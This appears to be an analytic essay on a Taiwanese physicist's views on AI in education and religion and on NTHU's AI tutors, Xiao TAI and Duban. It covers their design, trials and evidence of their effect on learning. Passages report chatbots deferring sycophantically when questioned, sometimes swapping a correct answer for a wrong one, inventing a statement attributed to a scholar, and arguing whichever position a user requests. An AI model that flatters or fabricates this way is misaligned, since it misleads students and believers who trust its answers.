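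### Does the claim about reliability still hold?

Language models have become much more accurate since Wang first called their output virtual knowledge. Kvarkadabra's *Plato in the Machine*, an undated essay from a Slovenian science site, describes the best models' answers as "almost always correct". It also calls the common remark that such a model "merely predicts the next word" technically accurate but a misleading simplification. John Kao, the president of Wang's university, is more cautious. Jung (2026), in *'AI is not God'*, reports his warning that AI can produce misleading or incomplete answers when its data are biased or incomplete. Neither claim is a measurement, and the two are compatible, since a model that is nearly always right can still give misleading answers.

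Taken literally, Wang's written claim that AI cannot guarantee correct answers still holds after this improvement, since a model that is right 99% of the time is still sometimes wrong. Higher accuracy could also make the remaining errors harder to catch. A student who asks such a model twenty questions a week would get a wrong answer about once every five weeks, and she may well have stopped checking by then.

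Read literally, though, the claim is also rather weak. Textbooks contain errors and teachers misremember things, so the lack of a guarantee of accuracy doesn't separate virtual knowledge from ordinary knowledge. His definition offers better grounds for the distinction. Every reader of a textbook sees the same page, which a class can discuss and an author can correct. A chatbot's answer depends on how the student asked and what she assumed, and often nobody else sees it.

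Most of the harms Wang describes would remain even if the model were perfectly reliable. The passive students in his 2023 slides become lazy because AI is convenient, and those who fell back with Xiao TAI had only asked it for answers. In *讀伴* (2026), his post introducing Duban, he writes that tools which summarise a book for students, such as Google's NotebookLM, look handy for writing reports but could be a disaster for learning, because the students have not read the book. He doesn't suggest that the summaries are wrong. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 essay, in which convenience was almost entirely positive and only reliability affected students' learning. That claim looks too narrow, mainly because of his own later observations.

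He does not seem to have withdrawn it explicitly, but his emphasis has changed. In the Duban post, he complains that general-purpose models produce ideas that look correct but are rather mediocre. He has also restated the contrast between the sciences and the humanities. Scientific knowledge, he writes, mostly has standard answers that are the same everywhere, and an assistant can help students understand them or work them out rigorously. In the humanities, what matters is often the process of thinking and feeling one's way through a text. Students can find new sides to a known answer, depending on their own culture and experience. On this account, even five excellent interpretations from a chatbot might get in the way if a student read them before forming her own view.

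### AI and Christian belief

In 2023 Wang wrote 道可道，非神道？, an essay on ChatGPT and the church. The title adapts the opening of the *Daodejing*, "The way that can be spoken is not the constant way", replacing "constant" with "God's" and adding a question mark. 道 ("way") can also mean "to speak", and Chinese Bibles use it for "the Word" at the start of John's Gospel, so it suits an essay about a machine that uses language well. He followed the essay with a list of common questions and answers on the same subject.

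In his 2025 essay for 航向月刊, Wang does not object to churches using AI for translation, posters, course planning and other office work, but he is more cautious about chatbots that answer questions of faith. General models have learned from far more text than any single church owns, and he considers them good enough for elementary questions. Many pastors, however, would like an AI of "pure faith" (信仰純正) that gives only answers they regard as sound, to protect believers from false information.

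Wang thinks this would cause worse problems than it solves. Believers would tend to treat its answers as absolute, even though a chatbot's answers change with the wording of the question and can reinforce the user's prejudices. Spiritual questions, unlike objective scientific ones, also have answers that depend on the background of the person asking. He adds that most churchgoers know what they believe but not why, and are easily led by slogans, so quick answers from an officially pure source would weaken their thinking further.

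Wang also worries that a church with money could gain the power to decide which traditions believers hear about. It could fine-tune a model by training it further on the church's own documents, or use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages in a chosen collection and gives them to the model along with the question. Wang writes that the church would say it was protecting believers while covering up its own shortcomings.

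He suggests that believers ask a general model to interpret a Bible passage from fundamentalist, charismatic, evangelical and liberal points of view, and to give the strengths and weaknesses of each reading. As an example, he links to ChatGPT's readings of 2 Kings 4:1–7, in which the prophet Elisha saves a widow from her creditors by multiplying her last jar of oil. He also suggests asking how a passage might apply to schoolchildren or housewives, and using AI to learn what sexual minorities or people dying of cancer need, so that Christians can care for them better.

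Chia-Sheng Huang (黃嘉生), a pastor who once worked at NASA, recommends nearly the opposite, though he was not replying to Wang. As Li (李, 2026) reports in *如何「用AI的腦，卻不被AI洗腦」？*, Huang tells users to specify which documents the AI should rely on, and to state their own position and the school they belong to. Otherwise they cannot know what school of thought an answer comes from, and he notes that most of the training data is secular. This is a difficulty for Wang, because a general model is no more neutral than a church's model. Its developers also chose the data and decided what counts as a good answer. Still, Huang and Wang are closer in practice than their advice sounds, because Huang's users choose the restriction themselves and know about it, and he also encourages them to have the AI argue against them.

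In *AI能放大能力，卻不能承擔呼召* (2026), Tian Wei (田偉) reports that the theologian Lu Yougong (盧有恭) warns of "theological flattening". AI can blend the views of different traditions into one answer that seems complete but loses their differences. Asking for each reading separately, as Wang advises, should reduce the blending. It won't ensure that charismatics would recognise the charismatic reading as their own, and Lu wants users to check such answers against the tradition itself. An assistant built by a charismatic church might do better on that one point.

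Checking an AI's answers is difficult for the people who most need to do it. In *從宣教契機到信仰危機* (2026), Tian reports that when the Bible scholar Cai Chunxi (蔡春曦) asked an AI about historical geography, it invented a statement and attributed it to his old teacher. Cai noticed because he knew the teacher's work. He also found that AI will argue for an early or a late date of the Exodus, whichever the user requests. That is useful to a scholar who can weigh the arguments, but a believer with four competent readings of 2 Kings and no way to choose between them might simply take the one she likes. If the AI also lists the strengths and weaknesses of each reading, as Wang recommends, it does part of the thinking that he wants her to practise.

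He has reason to worry about dependence, at least in the United States. In a Barna Group survey that Tian describes in *巴納研究* (2026), 48% of practising Christians were willing to trust AI to help with their spiritual growth. They trusted it more than non-practising Christians did, and much more than pastors. Being willing to trust AI doesn't mean depending on it, however. The survey also covered general AI as well as any that a church might build, so it supports Wang's warning about quick answers more than his case against doctrinally pure ones.

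In a postscript, Wang welcomes more AI tools for pastoral care and religious life, in many different versions. He objects only to promoting one as pure in order to exclude other denominations or theological views. By that standard, a church could presumably still build an assistant on its own teaching if it told users whose teaching it was and did not present other teachings as impure.

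## AI teaching assistants at National Tsing Hua University from 2023

NTHU set up a working group on ChatGPT in February 2023, less than three months after the chatbot came out, and on 1 May it published guidelines for using AI in teaching and learning. According to *NTHU's AI Virtual Assistant Makes Its Debut in Fall 2023* (NTHU, 2023), this made NTHU the first university in Taiwan to explicitly promote AI competence.

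The guidelines allowed teachers to permit AI use in a course on certain conditions. A set of prompts for courses on science, technology and society reproduces a model statement for courses that permit it this way. Students may use AI to look for topics, polish sentences or plan a structure, provided they briefly say how they used it. If a student hides their use of AI, the teacher can mark the work again or give it no marks. Teachers also have to declare AI-generated material in their own slides.

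In his general physics course that September, Wang gave students an AI assistant, Xiao TAI, and set homework questions that they had to use it to answer.

### How Xiao TAI works

Yu-En Ou (歐予恩), a master's student in physics, designed the platform and invented the assistant's character, a lively third-year student with short hair and tetrahedral earrings. Three other student teaching assistants, Qian-Rui Li, Chi-Ting Ho and Hao-Yun Hong, developed it with Ou and Wang. In his 2023 slides, Wang explains that a female character might counter stereotypes about who gets good grades in science, and that a friendly one would encourage both men and women to ask questions. Ou built the assistant because general physics classes have over a hundred students and too few human assistants.

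Xiao TAI originally ran on GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. It differed from ChatGPT mainly in its system prompt, the standing instructions from the developers that the program sends to the model with each student's question. The chat window sits beside the course notes, so a student can ask about a passage while reading it. The developers also prepared example situations, such as planning one's study, not understanding the textbook, or wanting someone to discuss a problem with, so that students could start without first learning to write good prompts. The assistant could also set practice questions, derive formulas, and write Python code for calculations and graphs. According to the university's Chinese-language announcement, when a student asked on the first day whether it had an Instagram account, it steered the conversation back to physics.

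University physics needs a lot of calculus, and Wang points out in his slides that Taiwan's 2019 school curriculum has no basic introduction to it in the last year of high school. He hoped Xiao TAI would help students fill this gap by themselves. He explained in class how ChatGPT works, and the human assistants demonstrated Xiao TAI in exercise sessions. Exams remained on paper, without AI, though a project report written with Xiao TAI could count as a make-up exam. NTHU similarly distinguishes controlled from uncontrolled assessment in its guidelines on AI and assessment, and asks teachers to decide which core abilities students should still show on their own.

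The assistant had some problems in its first term. At one point it stopped working because use had exceeded a preset monthly limit of $120. One student complained that it often apologised when questioned, even if it had been right. When the student asked why the third term of a result was 5x², Xiao TAI replied that this was a mistake, recalculated, and got 5x² again, which was correct. At other times it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Wang wants students to question what AI gives them, but questioning Xiao TAI made its answers less reliable. The student added that the team had quickly fixed many of the problems users reported.

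### Version 3 and the 2026 trial

By 2025 Xiao TAI was available to about 1,600 first-year students in science and engineering. Wang said in the abstract of a talk that year that NTHU had begun licensing it to other universities and that he planned to turn it from a chatbot into a wider learning platform. Version 3, which Wang described in July 2026, takes students through problems in stages, answers questions about lecture notes, sets quizzes and marks handwritten work.

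From 1 to 15 August 2026, teachers elsewhere could try this version for free. Wang offered about 50 places to university teachers of science and engineering and to high-school teachers of science and mathematics, who had to apply together with a class. Those who wanted to keep using it in the autumn would pay for maintenance and the language model, but not for development, which NTHU had already covered. Wang expected the price to be far below that of similar commercial products.

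Paying teachers can upload notes and question banks, see how much each student uses the assistant, and read the students' conversations with it. The conversations would show a teacher what a class has not understood. But some students probably prefer a chatbot because nobody sees their basic questions, and they may ask fewer if they know the teacher can read them.

### Do students learn more physics with it?

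Wang's main evidence is his preliminary finding that students who discussed problems in depth did better than those who only asked for answers. The finding draws on three years of usage data. In his July 2026 post, he gives no figures and does not say how many students the analysis covered or how it separated the two groups. For more on the assistant, he refers readers to an essay he wrote with Ou, 大學為何應導入AI助教以提升學生AI素養與學科能力 ("Why universities should adopt AI teaching assistants to improve students' AI literacy and subject ability").

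Students choose how to use the assistant, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 40 students in a class of 100 are motivated. They work hard between the midterm and the final and gain 10 points, whatever they do with Xiao TAI, while the other 60 gain nothing. The assistant has no effect on anyone's score, but the motivated students are more likely to enjoy discussing physics with it.

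| Invented example | Discussed in depth | Only asked for answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated students (gain 10 points) | 30 | 10 |
| Other students (gain 0 points) | 10 | 50 |
| Average gain | 7.5 | 1.7 |

Suppose an AI assistant has no effect and the class gains 4 points on average. Students who discussed with it gain 3.5 points more than that average, and those who asked it for answers gain 2.3 points less. This matches the pattern Wang reports, though nobody's score went down. If one group gains more than the class average, the rest must gain less than the average, so a relative decline doesn't show that asking for answers did any harm.

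Wang's post does not address this explanation. He could test part of it by comparing students who had similar grades and homework records before they started using Xiao TAI. The data would still only cover what students typed into Xiao TAI, so a student who discussed problems there and copied the answers from ChatGPT would count as one who discussed. NTHU's *清華磨課師平台新功能上線公告!AIGC 智慧助教【AI胖達】正式登場!* (2026) introduces another assistant for students, AI Panda, which accepts photographs of problems and helps solve them step by step on the university's online course platform.

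In a master's thesis from NTHU's physics department, *探究導向 AI 虛擬助教對108課綱學生學習表現之影響*, Wu (吳, 2025) studied General Physics B, a first-year course with more than 100 students each semester. Wang was on the examining committee. Average grades had dropped by over 13 points between the academic years 2021–22 and 2023–24, as students from the new school curriculum arrived. In 2024–25 the course introduced Xiao TAI and a collection of inquiry-based problems, and the averages rose by 5.39 points in the autumn semester and 4.00 in the spring.

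Comparing whole years avoids the problem of students choosing how to use the assistant, and both increases were statistically significant. However, the course introduced two tools at once, and an easier exam or a better-prepared class could have had the same effect. Few students used the inquiry problems, which required extra work and gave little feedback, so if either tool helped, it was more likely Xiao TAI.

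Wu also found that the exam results of students who used Xiao TAI regularly rose by 0.89 to 4.40 points, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The upper figure would be a worthwhile improvement, but none of the increases was statistically significant, and regular users were probably more motivated to begin with. Wu calls the trend positive but acknowledges the limited statistical power. The thesis doesn't contradict Wang, whose data cover more students and who was interested in how they used the assistant rather than how regularly, but it doesn't show a marked improvement.

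Studies elsewhere have the same difficulty. In *Analyzing Undergraduate Problem-Solving in Physics Through Interaction With an AI Chatbot*, Hashmi and Rebello (2025) gave 150 first-year mechanics students in the United States a chatbot that teaches by asking questions. The students' median rating for its overall effectiveness was 3.4 out of 5. The study also examined how the specificity of students' questions related to their performance, but a student has to understand a problem fairly well to ask a specific question about it. A better test would randomly assign classes to a version of Xiao TAI that requires discussion or one that answers directly, then compare their results in the same written exam. NTHU could do this fairly easily, with 1,600 students a year and exams that already exclude AI.

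### The theory behind the assistant

Wang thinks Xiao TAI is better than ChatGPT or Gemini at getting students to think because it is based on interactive learning theory. This seems to conflict with his October 2024 essay, in which he objected to fitting AI into teaching theories.

He may not have seen any conflict. The 2024 essay ends by directing readers to more information about Xiao TAI, NTHU's assistant, so he presumably thought the two were consistent. A theory can determine how an assistant replies, for instance by having it ask a question before giving a solution, and the student can still decide what to ask about and when to stop.

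That answers the complaint, but Wang also made a stronger claim in the essay. He believed that students exploring for themselves might learn more effectively, and with longer-lasting results, than students whom AI deliberately guides. Xiao TAI has since come to guide students more. In 2023 it was mostly a chat window with some suggested ways to begin, whereas version 3 divides a problem into stages, tests the student and marks the work. Wang's own reading of the usage data also favours guidance. If students who only ask for answers do fall behind, letting those students decide how to use AI is a bad plan. The more guided system Wang has built seems more sensible than the approach he recommended in 2024.

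He also considers the difference in grades a lesson in AI literacy that students can experience for themselves, and a better one than general advice. This seems doubtful, because a student who copies answers sees only her own grade and can easily blame a low one on a hard exam. To learn the lesson, she would need someone to tell her how the other group did.

### Prompt sets for the humanities

For humanities courses, NTHU started with simpler tools, prompts that students could copy into ChatGPT and adapt. In September 2023, the humanities AI centre released a set for philosophy and another for courses on science, technology and society, in addition to the general set of fifteen prompts. Gan Zhenrong (甘偵蓉) led work on the general set and Lin Wen-Yuan on the set for science, technology and society, and Wang and Ou helped with both. Lin's set came out under a programme for public AI run by the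 humanities department of Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council. The prompts had over 4,000 views in less than a week.

Lin tells students that the purpose of the set is to practise analysis, not to get information from AI. A typical prompt asks ChatGPT to act as a teacher and put one question at a time about Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm. ChatGPT should move on after a correct answer, hint at the right direction after a wrong one, and reveal the answer only after two failed attempts. In another exercise, ChatGPT plays one article's author and the student defends a second article against it.

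The longest exercise comes from Lin's own teaching. The student works through a news story in six steps, with ChatGPT asking the questions:

1. What is the problem, and why is it controversial?
2. What material does the discussion use?
3. Does it concentrate on people, symbols, objects or institutions?
4. How would it look from one of the other angles?
5. Who or what should be part of the story but has been left out?
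6. What does the student think, from her own position?

The set warns that the 2023 versions of ChatGPT may invent facts, and that their Chinese may come mainly from simplified-character sources, with possible political censorship. It advises students to check answers with Google and to avoid leading questions, because ChatGPT tends to give the answers they suggest. It also warns that a student may not be able to tell when ChatGPT corrects them wrongly, though a teacher may notice. This last problem affects the whole method, because a chatbot that asks the questions also has to judge the answers, so it needs to be reliable even if the student never asks it for a fact. The set therefore recommends using the prompts in a course with a teacher's guidance.

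Cho-Ying Li (李卓穎), the historian who heads NTHU's College of Humanities and Social Sciences, found similar strengths and weaknesses. *NTHU Integrates Generative AI Teaching into the Humanities and Social Sciences* (NTHU, 2024) reports that he started a course in which students used ChatGPT on historical sources and collected their prompts into a new set. ChatGPT could divide unpunctuated classical Chinese into sentences with up to 90% accuracy, better than beginners, but it sometimes suggested nonexistent articles when asked where to look for sources. Li also had it join discussion groups or argue the opposing side, which he thought deepened the discussion. He later advised the students who built Duban.

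### Duban

Wang wrote in his post introducing Duban that people began asking for a humanities assistant as soon as Xiao TAI came out. His group took three years to make one, which he attributes to the humanities being harder to serve. A physics assistant can work towards a standard answer, but a humanities assistant has to engage with each student's background, which a program does not know in advance. He adds that existing products for practising English conversation or collecting literature are only tools and do not accompany students while they learn.

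The contrast is real but somewhat overstated. Wang's complaint about students who only want answers implies that physics students also have to go through the reasoning themselves, though in physics it is easy to check afterwards whether they have done so.

When a student or teacher uploads a text to Duban (讀伴, "reading companion"), it analyses the text before any conversation starts. It first uses four layers taken from Hayden White, an American theorist who argued that historians shape the past into stories much as novelists do. It then analyses the text again from the viewpoints of literature, history, philosophy and sociology. Students do not see these analyses, because Wang does not want ready-made ideas to get in the way of their own judgement.

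The student then chooses a conversation partner. The guide asks questions that follow her line of thought, the critic challenges her views, and the explorer looks for new possibilities with her. She can start a side branch from any sentence and later return to the main discussion. At the end, Duban turns her questions, ideas and unresolved points into reading notes.

Wang published one of the hidden analyses as a sample. It covers the biography of Boyi by the Han dynasty historian Sima Qian. Boyi and his brother Shuqi starved to death because they refused to eat the grain of the Zhou dynasty, which they thought had taken power wrongly.

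| Layer | Duban's reading of the biography |
|---|---|
| Figure of speech | Mainly irony: Sima Qian doubts the belief that Heaven favours good people |
| Plot | Mainly tragedy: good men starve, while a notorious robber lives to old age |
| Argument | Individual cases in their context, not a general law of reward and punishment |
| Ideology | Conservative on the surface, in its praise of loyalty, with radical doubt about Heaven's justice underneath |

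According to the analysis, Sima Qian created the tension between praise and doubt deliberately. It includes a way to test this claim, which would fail if he routinely expressed the same doubt in his comments in other biographies. It also separates statements in the text from its own inferences, and includes a caution that White's Western categories may not suit Chinese historical writing.

The analysis is also a definite interpretation, and Wang intends it to keep the discussion close to the text's overall structure. If a student reads the biography as sincere praise of loyalty, which the analysis treats as a later distortion, Duban's questions may keep pushing her towards irony without her knowing why. She cannot argue with this interpretation as she could with one in a book, because she cannot see it. The 2023 prompt sets did not have this problem, because the student could read and change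 every instruction. Duban could show her the analysis after the discussion, which would still protect her first thoughts.

For now Wang relies on teachers, who are meant to be able to check and edit the analysis. But the July 2026 test version has only the student side, so presumably nobody reviews the analyses of texts that users upload.

He has asked these users to fill in a questionnaire, and plans to invite some of them to about three paid discussions. Their answers should help improve the program, but will mostly show whether people like it. To find out whether Duban improves reading, Wang could have some students use it while others read the same text alone, then ask a teacher to grade both groups' essays without knowing which group wrote them.
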